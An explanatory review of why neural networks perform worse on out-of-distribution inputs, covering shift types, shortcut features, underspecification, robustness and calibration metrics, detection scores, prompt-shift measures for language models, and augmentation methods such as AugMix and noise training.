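# Closing the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution behaviour in neural networks

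## Why networks behave differently on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. Developers then test the network on examples they held back from the same collection. A good score is evidence only that the network will do well on new inputs from the same source. A network that passed the test often does worse when its inputs change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or users change their phrasing. Research on out-of-distribution behaviour examines this drop, its causes and ways to reduce it.

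Let P(x, y) be the probability that the training data pair an input x with a correct answer y. An input drawn from P is in-distribution, or familiar. An input from a source or conditions that the training data did not cover is out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. A distribution shift is a difference between P and Q, the distribution of the data the network is later used on. The gap is the difference in a stated measure of behaviour, usually accuracy, between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes the error under Q as the error under P plus a term for the change in distribution. Held-out tests estimate the error under P but do not measure this added term.

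Shifts come in several kinds. The inputs can change while the correct answers stay the same (covariate shift), as when a classifier trained on daytime street photographs receives ones taken at night. New categories can appear, such as dog breeds missing from the training set. The relation between input and answer can also change (concept shift). Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of asking which team Messi plays for, where a model trained before 2023 may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. They also list label shift, where only the proportions of the answers change, as when flu becomes common in winter but each flu patient looks much as before. Zhao warns that calling something "covariate shift" helps only if the correct answers really did stay the same, which someone has to check.

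### Shortcut features

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cows from camels, and in 95 of every 100 training photographs the cow stands on grass or the camel stands on sand. The classifier could use the animal's shape, which gives the right answer wherever the photograph comes from, or the colour of the ground, which gives the right answer in 95% of the training photographs. Ground colour is little more than an average over pixels, so training can find it early, while recognising shape requires detecting humps and legs from many angles and in many poses. Once the classifier has learned the colour rule, it makes errors on only five photographs in 100, and these provide only a weak training signal for learning shape.

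The held-out photographs come from the same collection, so the colour rule scores 95% on them too, and the test doesn't reveal the problem. The rule scores 50% in a zoo where both animals stand on either surface equally often, and zero on cows at the beach.

Zhao gives the general version. The answer y is +1 or −1. A core feature always has the same sign as y, while a spurious feature has the same sign as y with probability p, which depends on the environment. If p is 0.95 in every training environment, the data contain no sign that the spurious feature is unstable. But if p varies between training environments, such as sets of photographs from different countries, a training method has a chance of identifying the feature whose link to y holds everywhere.

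*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information from the doctor's examination that the image of the lesion lacks, in which case a network would have to use it to get the best possible score on those data. The marks would be missing in deployment, because the network would be part of making the diagnosis. The training objective therefore conflicts directly with the intended use, and more data of the same sort would not help.

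### Underspecification

Such conflicts don't fully explain why networks fail on unfamiliar inputs, because D'Amour and colleagues observed that two networks trained in the same way often fail differently. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different networks with equally strong held-out performance. Similarly, a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions that fit equally well.

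The team retrained the same pipeline with different random seeds, which alter arbitrary details such as the starting weights, and confirmed that the held-out scores matched. It then ran the networks on stress tests, which probe behaviour that held-out data do not cover. A similar drop across all seeds would suggest a conflict built into the data, whereas results that vary between seeds suggest that the data did not determine the behaviour being tested. The team found evidence of this second problem, called underspecification, in every application it tried: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

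*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates how functions that fit the training data equally well can differ widely outside the training range. Between −π and π, the sine curve and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial differ by less than 0.01. If measurement noise is larger than this difference, no test inside the training range can distinguish them. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

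The cow classifier becomes such a case if the ground matches the animal in all 100 photographs. Shape and colour then give the same accuracy, and which one the network uses depends on the architecture, the optimiser and luck. A network that uses shape would be just as accurate on familiar photographs, and D'Amour and colleagues likewise suggest that enforcing the right tendencies need not reduce accuracy on familiar inputs. However, accuracy on familiar inputs cannot be used to identify the better network.

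### How networks extrapolate

A network returns an output for any input of the right format, however far that input lies from the training data. Many of the theoretical results concern ReLU networks, whose units pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies one linear formula (plus a constant) in each. A straight line in any direction eventually enters a last region, and that region's formula applies from there on. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the curve x² with training data between −3 and 3. The slope near x = 3 is about 6, so beyond that point a ReLU network roughly follows the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 that line gives 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing as x increases.

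For classifiers the same geometry produces overconfidence, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved. A classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Now multiply an input by a growing factor α. In the last region every score is a straight line in α, so the top class's lead over each rival also grows in proportion to α. The confidence equals

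1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead over rival)),

with the sum running over the rivals. As the leads grow, the sum shrinks to nothing and the confidence approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in that region. Dividing all scores by a fixed "temperature", a common way of correcting overconfidence, does not prevent it, because the leads outgrow any fixed divisor.

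The theorem requires inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values have a maximum. On real images the effect is weaker but still present. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence fell from 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images to 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on noise. A confidence of 0.800 is still far too high for house numbers, because none of the ten labels fits them.

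That dip is an example of a broader pattern. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that, across eight image and text datasets, predictions tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best single answer a network could give without using its input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes.

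Kang and colleagues explain the drift toward a constant answer by how signals pass through the layers. After training, the weight matrices respond mainly to the few directions in which familiar inputs vary. The internal representation of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, fixed numbers added at each layer, which the team measured to add up to roughly the best constant answer. In networks that predict a mean and a variance, the predicted variance rose as inputs moved further from the training data, so the drift is not simply a shrinking of the outputs. The drift has exceptions, including adversarial inputs (inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes), and the team does not claim to know exactly when it occurs.

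Rocha and colleagues hold that the theorem about runaway confidence and the experimental finding of retreat to a constant are both right in their own settings. In their account, the outputs of small regression networks without normalisation run away, while those of networks with high-dimensional inputs and normalisation layers tend to settle at a constant. Theory supports the part about normalisation. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, a single layer that rescales activations to a standard size keeps the expected output bounded everywhere. Without such a layer, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. Softmax, which Rocha and colleagues note keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, cannot explain the difference, because the classifiers in the overconfidence theorem also end in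 a softmax.

The CIFAR-10 figures are compatible with both results. Confidence on house numbers moved toward the constant of 0.10 but stopped at 0.80. The drift looks real but too incomplete to serve as a warning by itself. Predicting the constant is still a failure, and Rocha and colleagues think it may be the more dangerous kind, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

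The constant prediction that networks drift towards on unfamiliar inputs depends on the training objective, which gives designers some control over it. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it should abstain more often. These networks did, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained on the same images. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports a similar effect in language models. When a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, it falls back on the typical response that its fine-tuning attached to unfamiliar examples. The models guessed at random under one reward function and abstained under another.

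### Two goals

"Closing the gap" can mean keeping answers correct when the inputs change, such as still recognising a pedestrian at night. It can also mean making confidence as trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time on both. A network can do well at one and badly at the other. Zhao describes a medical classifier that has excellent accuracy on the images it accepts but declines to judge any from a new scanner, which makes it useless to a hospital with that scanner.

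Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, consider arbitrary extrapolation a problem only when it comes without a well-calibrated measure of uncertainty. But they note that when a neural network produces the uncertainty estimate, that estimate also behaves arbitrarily where there were no training data.

Which goal is achievable depends on the kind of shift. Both goals are achievable for the night photographs. When a dog's breed is not on the classifier's list, no answer can be correct, so the best possible result is low confidence. Both goals are harder to achieve for the Messi question, because its wording is the same before and after the transfer and nothing in the input marks it as unfamiliar.

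### What is unfamiliar to a language model

House numbers are clearly not among CIFAR-10's ten categories, but we cannot be as sure what is unfamiliar to a language model trained on web text. Zhao describes such a model's training data as a weighted mixture of many sources, usually opaque to outsiders, who therefore cannot list what it covers. A benchmark meant to test unfamiliar inputs may closely resemble pages in the mixture, which would make the model look more robust than it is.

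Full access to the training data would not settle whether an input is unfamiliar. Almost any long prompt is a new sequence of words, but most are built from familiar pieces, and there is no agreed measure of how different a text must be to count as a new kind of input. Using the probability that the model assigns to a text is close to circular, because the measure would then depend on the model being tested. Training also happens in stages, so a request may be common on the web but missing from the later fine-tuning that taught the model when to refuse. Zhao also counts the answer format, the scoring rule and the judge as parts of the distribution, so these can shift as well as the input. A workable substitute is to choose one specific change, such as adding misleading text to a request, and compare behaviour with and without it.

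Researchers disagree about the remedy, and their proposals fall into five groups. The first is to train the network on corrupted copies of its inputs, so that noise or irrelevant text no longer changes the output. The second is to use meta-learning, which trains the network on many tasks or simulated shifts, or to add a second model that judges or repairs the first. The third is to broaden the data and build better models, so that fewer inputs are unfamiliar. The fourth is to change which features the network learns, or to keep updating it on the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment. The fifth is to accept that errors will persist and have the network report its uncertainty, so that a person or a safer system can take over.

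## How the gap is measured

The simplest measure of the gap is the absolute drop, which is accuracy on familiar inputs minus accuracy on unfamiliar ones. With P and Q as before,

drop = acc(P) − acc(Q).

A classifier that labels 90% of daytime photographs correctly but only 72% of night photographs has an accuracy drop of 18 percentage points. The drop is hard to interpret because it depends partly on how difficult the new inputs are and how accurate the classifier was on the original ones.

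### Correcting for difficulty

Fog often hides the object in a photograph, while extra brightness rarely does. A network's average error on damaged images therefore depends heavily on which kinds of damage a benchmark includes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, dealt with this by dividing by the errors of a reference network. They applied 15 corruptions, among them fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, to test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each corruption came in five severities. If E(f, s, c) is the share of images that network f misclassifies under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

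CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, s, c) / Σ E(AlexNet, s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities and AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet, improved mCE to 76.7, but it also made fewer mistakes on undamaged images (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%), which lowers mCE. The relative version of the measure subtracts each network's clean error from every term before summing. On this version, Hendrycks and Dietterich found next to no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets, and perhaps a slight decline, so the newer networks did better on damaged images mostly because they did better on all images.

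Another way to correct for difficulty is to find out how well a model would have done if it had trained on the new kind of data. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give a thought experiment. A model trained on domain A scores 90 there and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B would score 80 on B, while one trained on C would score only 70 on C. The usual drop, which they call the source drop, is 15 points in both cases. The target drop compares the model with one trained on the target domain, and it is 5 points for B and −5 for C. On C, then, the model has nothing to recover, because C is simply harder. In general,

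source drop = target drop + (score of A's model on A − score of the target's model on the target).

Calderon and colleagues measured the source drop and the target drop in more than 14,000 domain shifts across seven language tasks, and found that a large source drop was often due to a harder target domain. But measuring the target drop requires labelled training data from the new domain, which developers may not have when their model is used in a new hospital or by a new group of users.

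### Worst-group accuracy

An average can also conceal a group of inputs on which the network fails. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over a set of predefined groups:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of acc(g).

The cow classifier that relies on ground colour averages 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, pairs land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds to form four groups. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that a network with ordinary training had an accuracy of 98.1% when each group was weighted by its share of the training data, 88.1% when the groups were weighted equally, and 70.7% on the worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the average was 95.3% and the worst group 44.9%. The proportional average is a common choice, although *Mitigating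 Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) acknowledges that it reveals less about differences between groups.

Someone has to define the groups beforehand, and the right definition depends on the use. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, uses accuracy in the world region where it is lowest for satellite images. For product reviews, it uses accuracy at the 10th percentile of users, because with thousands of reviewers, the lowest accuracy for any one of them would mostly reflect chance.

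### Why a small drop can mislead

A model's performance can drop little on changed inputs because it was already poor on familiar ones. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot-control models on tabletop tasks with changes such as moved objects and altered cameras. When the changes were in place before the robot started, π0's success rate fell least, by 25.1 points, but it succeeded in only 63.8% of the ordinary tasks and 38.6% of the changed ones. MolmoAct2's rate fell slightly more, by 26.0 points, but it still succeeded in 71.2% of the changed tasks. Ranking the models by drop would put π0 first, even though MolmoAct2 would be the better choice for practical use.

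Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, respond by reporting two scores. They study models that predict where vehicles will move, and build shifts by dividing about 45,000 recorded driving scenarios in different ways. One division holds out the scenes with the most irrelevant traffic, another the scenes most relevant to safety, and another a set of distinctive road layouts. Both scores start from the ratio

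error of a reference model / error of the tested model,

which is above 1 when the tested model is better. The team takes the geometric mean of the ratios for familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so that a good result on one cannot fully make up for a bad result on the other. It then averages over five error measures.

The two scores differ only in the reference. For quality, it is a naive model that receives the vehicle's own past path but no map and no information about other traffic. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on a random division of the data. Averaged over the three shifts, the scores are:

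| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model is the most stable but by far the least useful. On the held-out road layouts, the best of its six guesses missed the vehicle's final position by 7.7 metres on average, against 2.9 for Wayformer. The choice of layouts also helped its stability, because most were long, straight roads that a model without a map can handle. AutoBot is the least stable, yet on all three sets of unfamiliar scenes its predicted paths came too close to other vehicles less often than any other model's. Quality is also a flawed measure, because a different naive model would change every score. Navarro and colleagues regard the choice of reference as an open problem.

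### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare each network with what is normal for networks of its accuracy. They plotted accuracy on a familiar test set against accuracy on an unfamiliar one for 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and the points lay close to a line. Effective robustness is a network's height above that line:

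ρ(f) = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f)),

where β(x) is the accuracy on unfamiliar inputs that the line predicts for a network with accuracy x on familiar ones. Accuracies cannot go below 0 or above 1, so researchers fit the line after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)):

logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b.

Suppose the fit gives w = 0.79 and b = −0.69. The line then predicts 60% for a network with 80% accuracy on familiar inputs and 74% for one with 90%. Model A falls from 80% to 60%, as predicted, so its effective robustness is 0. Model B falls from 90% to 72%, two points below the prediction, so its effective robustness is −2 points. B drops less than A (18 points against 20), but a typical network at 90% would drop by only 16.

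B is still 12 points more accurate than A on unfamiliar inputs, and would usually be the better one to deploy. Effective robustness is meant for judging whether a training method helps on unfamiliar inputs beyond improving general accuracy. Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs when a developer applies the method to a given network. One measure can be positive while the other is negative. Networks trained to resist adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. But in a comparison using ResNet-50 networks, such methods lowered accuracy on the changed frames by 8.5 points on average. The networks lay above the line because their accuracy on the original frames was low too.

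The line also depends on which test set is treated as in-distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC networks appeared more robust when ImageNet accuracy was on the horizontal axis, but the ImageNet networks mostly appeared more robust when YFCC accuracy was used instead. A network tends to score low on a test set unlike its training data, so treating that test set as in-distribution lowers the out-of-distribution accuracy that the line predicts for the network and makes it look more robust.

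Their remedy is to predict from both accuracies at once, which turns the line into a plane:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b.

On one variant of CIFAR-10, networks trained on ImageNet had an apparent effective robustness of 3.9 points when the prediction used only CIFAR-10 accuracy, and 0.6 points when it used both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet accuracy. This correction would be hard to apply to most language models, because outsiders would not know which in-distribution test sets to include.

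### Calibration error

When the goal is trustworthy confidence, the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, for example one bin for each ten-point range. They compare the average confidence in each bin, conf(m), with the share of its predictions that are right, acc(m), and weight the difference by the number of predictions in the bin:

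ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which are grouped into bins by confidence. If 60 have 90% confidence and 48 of those are right, that bin's accuracy is 80%, so its error is 10 points. If the other 40 have 60% confidence and 24 are right, their bin has no error. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these errors, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions, or 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The calibration gap is the ECE on unfamiliar inputs minus the ECE on familiar ones.

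Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were much more confident than their accuracy justified. This no longer holds in general, even for image classifiers. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later model families were accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet.

Binning can make the measured error too low or too high. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns. Suppose a bin holds 50 predictions at 72% confidence, of which 31 are right, and 50 at 78%, of which 44 are right. Each half is off by 10 points, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so its measured error is zero. Chance raises the measured error, because even a perfectly calibrated network rarely gets exactly the expected number of answers right in each bin, and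 every deviation counts as error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a squared version of the measure has a similar bias, which fades only when the number of examples grows faster than the number of bins. A network can therefore appear worse calibrated on a small unfamiliar test set than on a large familiar one, even when it is equally well calibrated on both.

A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. With ten equally common classes, a network that gives every input 10% confidence in the same label is perfectly calibrated. ECE is also a poor measure when none of the labels fits, because accuracy is then zero in every bin and ECE is just the average confidence. It would be 0.80 for the CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested on house numbers. No ten-class softmax could bring it below 0.10, since the ten probabilities must add up to 1. For inputs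 like these, it makes more sense to measure whether the network can detect that they are unfamiliar.

### Detection measures

A detector gives each input a score, here with higher scores for inputs that seem more familiar. The network's highest class probability is the most basic choice. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of input. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark that compares dozens of detectors, explain it as a probability:

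AUROC = Pr(score of a random familiar input > score of a random unfamiliar input).

Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar input scores higher in five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

In use, a detector needs a threshold. The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) sets it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and then reports the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. Written with a threshold γ, following *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022),

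FPR95 = Pr(score ≥ γ | unfamiliar), with γ chosen so that Pr(score ≥ γ | familiar) = 0.95.

This definition treats familiar inputs as the positive class. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats unfamiliar inputs as positive, so readers should check the convention before comparing figures.

Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the share of alarms that are false does. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 20% flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which is 495, so about 86% of its alarms are false. Results also depend on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. *OpenOOD* separates "near" test sets, which contain new categories in a similar style of image, from "far" ones, where the style is clearly different too.

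### Measures for language models

Adding irrelevant or misleading text to a request turns a clean prompt into a wrapped prompt. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use multiple-choice questions in which the added text promotes a wrong answer. One of them concerns the effect of inflation on savings, and the wrapped version adds "THE ANSWER IS C" when the right answer is D. The biased reasoning rate is

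BRR = Pr(planted answer | wrapped prompt) − Pr(planted answer | clean prompt).

If a model chooses the planted answer on 22% of wrapped prompts and 7% of clean ones, its BRR is 15 points. The subtraction removes mistakes the model would have made anyway, which the simpler sycophancy rate (22% here) includes. But BRR misses cases where a hint confuses the model into a different wrong answer. The invariance rate captures these cases because it measures the share of pairs of clean and wrapped prompts in which the final answer stays the same. However, it also counts a model as consistent when it gives the same wrong answer twice.

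Seegmiller and Preum introduced LENS in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) to test shifts in real use, which do not come as matched pairs. LENS uses prompts people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They divided the prompts by time, by user group (when people started and how much they used the service) and by location, which gave 192 pairings of training prompts with a different set of test prompts. They fine-tuned three open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 27 training sets, which made 81 models. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the target period, group or place, and judged which were better. As with the target drop, both models are tested on the same prompts, so a harder test set affects both.

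The models lost 73% of these contests on average. With later prompts they lost 44% and won 37%, and they tended to lose more as the delay grew. With prompts from other user groups they lost 87% and won 2%, and with prompts from other places they lost 88% and won 1%.

These figures are shares of contests lost. They don't measure how much worse the answers were, and a slight but consistent disadvantage would produce the same results. The difference between time and the other two shifts may also be partly due to the design. The oracle for a given month trained on all the months up to it, including those its opponent had trained on, while the other oracles trained only on the target group or place. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact repeats but found that heavy users often send variations on one template, so an oracle could have trained on near-copies of its test prompts. Some prompts from Paris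 were in French, despite a filter for English. LENS is good evidence that fine-tuning on the target users' own prompts helps, but weaker evidence of how badly the other models would serve those users.

### How unfamiliar is a test set?

A drop of 20 points means one thing if the test inputs barely differ from the training data and another if they differ completely. One family of measures uses the network's internal representation of an input, a list of numbers z. The Mahalanobis distance, one of the scores in *OpenOOD*, compares z with the average representation μ_c of each class c and takes the nearest:

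d(x) = min over c of √((z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)),

where S describes how the training representations spread out in each direction. A simpler alternative is the distance to the nearest training examples. Both can miss a change that the network has learned to ignore. A classifier that relies entirely on ground colour would represent a cow on sand much like a camel on sand, so the cow would seem familiar just when the classifier was about to mislabel it.

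Other measures compare whole collections of text. LENS uses MAUVE, which converts each prompt into a representation, divides the space of representations into cells and compares how often the two collections fall into each cell. It is close to 1 for matching collections and close to 0 for very different ones. MAUVE also falls when only the mix changes. If coding questions rise from 10% of prompts to 60%, the score goes down even if the training data contained plenty of them. The Δ-score measures how typical the new prompts are of the training collection:

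Δ = Pr(a random training prompt is no more typical of the training prompts than a random new one).

The measure equals 0.5 when nothing has changed and falls as the new prompts become less typical. It would not fall if users began sending only the most ordinary requests, although that is also a shift.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

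exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)).

In LENS, this surprise measure hardly distinguished real shifts from random divisions of the data, and prompts from other user groups scored slightly lower on it than randomly chosen ones. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had been trained on so much text before fine-tuning that few prompts could score high.

The most direct approach is to search the training data for wording similar to the test inputs. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts shared sequences of one to four words. Checks for longer shared sequences can find test questions that also appear in the training data. Both methods miss paraphrases, and a shared template can make two different requests look alike.

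The LENS results make it possible to compare some of these distances with the losses:

| Shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Contests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random division | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | not tested |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% |
| Location | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% |

The user groups' prompts were closest to the training data by all three measures, yet the models lost about twice as often on these as on later prompts. The distances were more informative within a single kind of shift. For example, prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar (MAUVE 0.54), and models trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of their contests on California's, compared with 88% for the average pair of places.

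## The view that networks should train on corrupted copies: images and tables

The case for this view is that many shifts are easy to simulate. A developer who expects fog doesn't have to wait for foggy photographs, because a program can add fog to existing ones, at any density, and the labels carry over for free. Fog then stops being unfamiliar. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, write the aim as

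min over θ of E_h E_(x,y) [ L(f_θ(h(x)), y) ],

where f_θ is a network with weights θ, h is a randomly chosen corruption, E is an average, and L is the loss, the number that training reduces. The formula assumes that h never changes the correct answer y.

The same method can stop a network from relying on a shortcut. If a developer pastes the cows and camels onto random ground, ground colour no longer predicts the animal, so using it no longer reduces training error. Painting surgical ink onto random skin images would remove the link between ink and cancer, though it would probably lower accuracy on the original test images. In both examples the developer has to know in advance what will change. Whether the method also helps with changes that nobody simulated is a separate dispute.

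### Labels and agreement

Suppose a classifier gives a clean photograph a 99% probability of "cow" and its foggy copy only 60%. Data augmentation trains on the foggy copy with the label "cow", which pushes the 60% towards 100%. A consistency penalty pushes the two outputs towards each other and makes no use of the label. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant representation learning for robust deep networks*, put both into one loss:

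α · L(clean image, label) + β · L(copy, label) + γ · distance(clean image, copy).

The distance compares the network's internal activations on the two images. Setting β and γ to zero gives ordinary training, and setting α and γ to zero gives augmentation alone. The team tried the variants on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, using copies with altered brightness, contrast and colour noise. The error rates were:

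| Training | Clean images | Changes used in training | Hue and saturation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.8% | 23.2% | 39.7% |
| Copies only | 18.7% | 20.3% | 38.7% |
| Clean images and copies together | 18.3% | 20.2% | 38.5% |
| The same, with the penalty | 17.6% | 19.8% | 38.9% |

Most of the improvement on altered images came from training on the copies. The penalty improved results slightly more on altered images and rather more on clean ones. It also works without labels. When only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images had labels, applying the penalty to the other 46,000 cut the error from 21.5% to 18.2%.

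A penalty on disagreement between outputs cannot be the whole loss, because a network can avoid it entirely by giving the same useless output for every image. Every method below needs a way to rule out this solution, which researchers call collapse.

### AugMix

Networks trained on one corruption often memorise it, so a good method needs variety. But applying many changes in a row can leave an image unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, get variety by mixing several lightly altered versions of the same image:

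1. Build three chains, each applying one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image x, using a random number m between 0 and 1: x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · Σ wᵢ · chainᵢ(x).
4. Repeat with new random choices to get a second copy, x″.

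The network then predicts class probabilities p, p′ and p″ for the original and the two copies. If M is the average of the three predictions, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS = ⅓ · [KL(p‖M) + KL(p′‖M) + KL(p″‖M)], where KL(p‖M) = Σ p_c · log(p_c / M_c)

with the sum running over the classes c. The full loss is L(p, y) + λ · JS, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The label y applies only to the clean image, so the copies influence training purely through the demand for agreement.

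For example, suppose a two-class classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 on the original and the first copy but 0.3 on the second. The average is 0.7 and the divergence is 0.19. The divergence would be zero if all three predictions agreed, and it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, which limits the effect of one badly garbled copy.

In the original 2019 results, AugMix reduced one network's error from 26.9% to 11.2% on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10 test images. Random chains alone reduced the error to 17.0%, and adding the divergence term reduced it to 14.7%. Mixing the chains without the divergence term gave 13.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variety of the augmentations, and the divergence term contributed about two further points. AugMix also reduced a squared-error version of the calibration error on the corrupted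 images, from 23.0% to 8.5% averaged over four networks.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as blur, noise, and changes in contrast or brightness.

### Training on noise

Adding random noise to every pixel is one of the simplest corruptions, but early attempts to gain robustness from it had mixed results. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) attributed much of the disagreement to the strength of the noise. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half the images in each batch. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, while earlier teams had used much larger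 or much smaller values.

Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%. Gaussian noise is one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, so the overall gain makes the method look better than it is. On the 12 corruptions that are not noise, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, a smaller but still surprising gain for a network trained only on noise. AugMix reached 50.4% on the same 12.

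Rusak and colleagues then replaced the fixed noise with learned noise. A small generator network, with weights φ, turns random numbers into whatever noise most confuses the classifier, and the classifier trains against it:

min over θ, max over φ of E_(x,y) E_δ [ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where δ is a noise sample from the generator. All samples have the same overall size, so the generator cannot win simply by adding more noise. The two networks take turns to train. In each batch half the images stay clean, 30% receive noise from the current generator and 20% receive noise from saved earlier versions, which keeps the classifier from forgetting them.

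Training with learned noise brought ImageNet-C accuracy to 51.1%, or 47.7% excluding the noise corruptions, only slightly better than well-tuned Gaussian noise. A version that let neighbouring pixels vary together produced flecks a little like snow and improved accuracy on the snow corruption. Combining this version with photographs redrawn in other visual styles gave the best result, 52.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by two percentage points.

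### Corrupted views without labels

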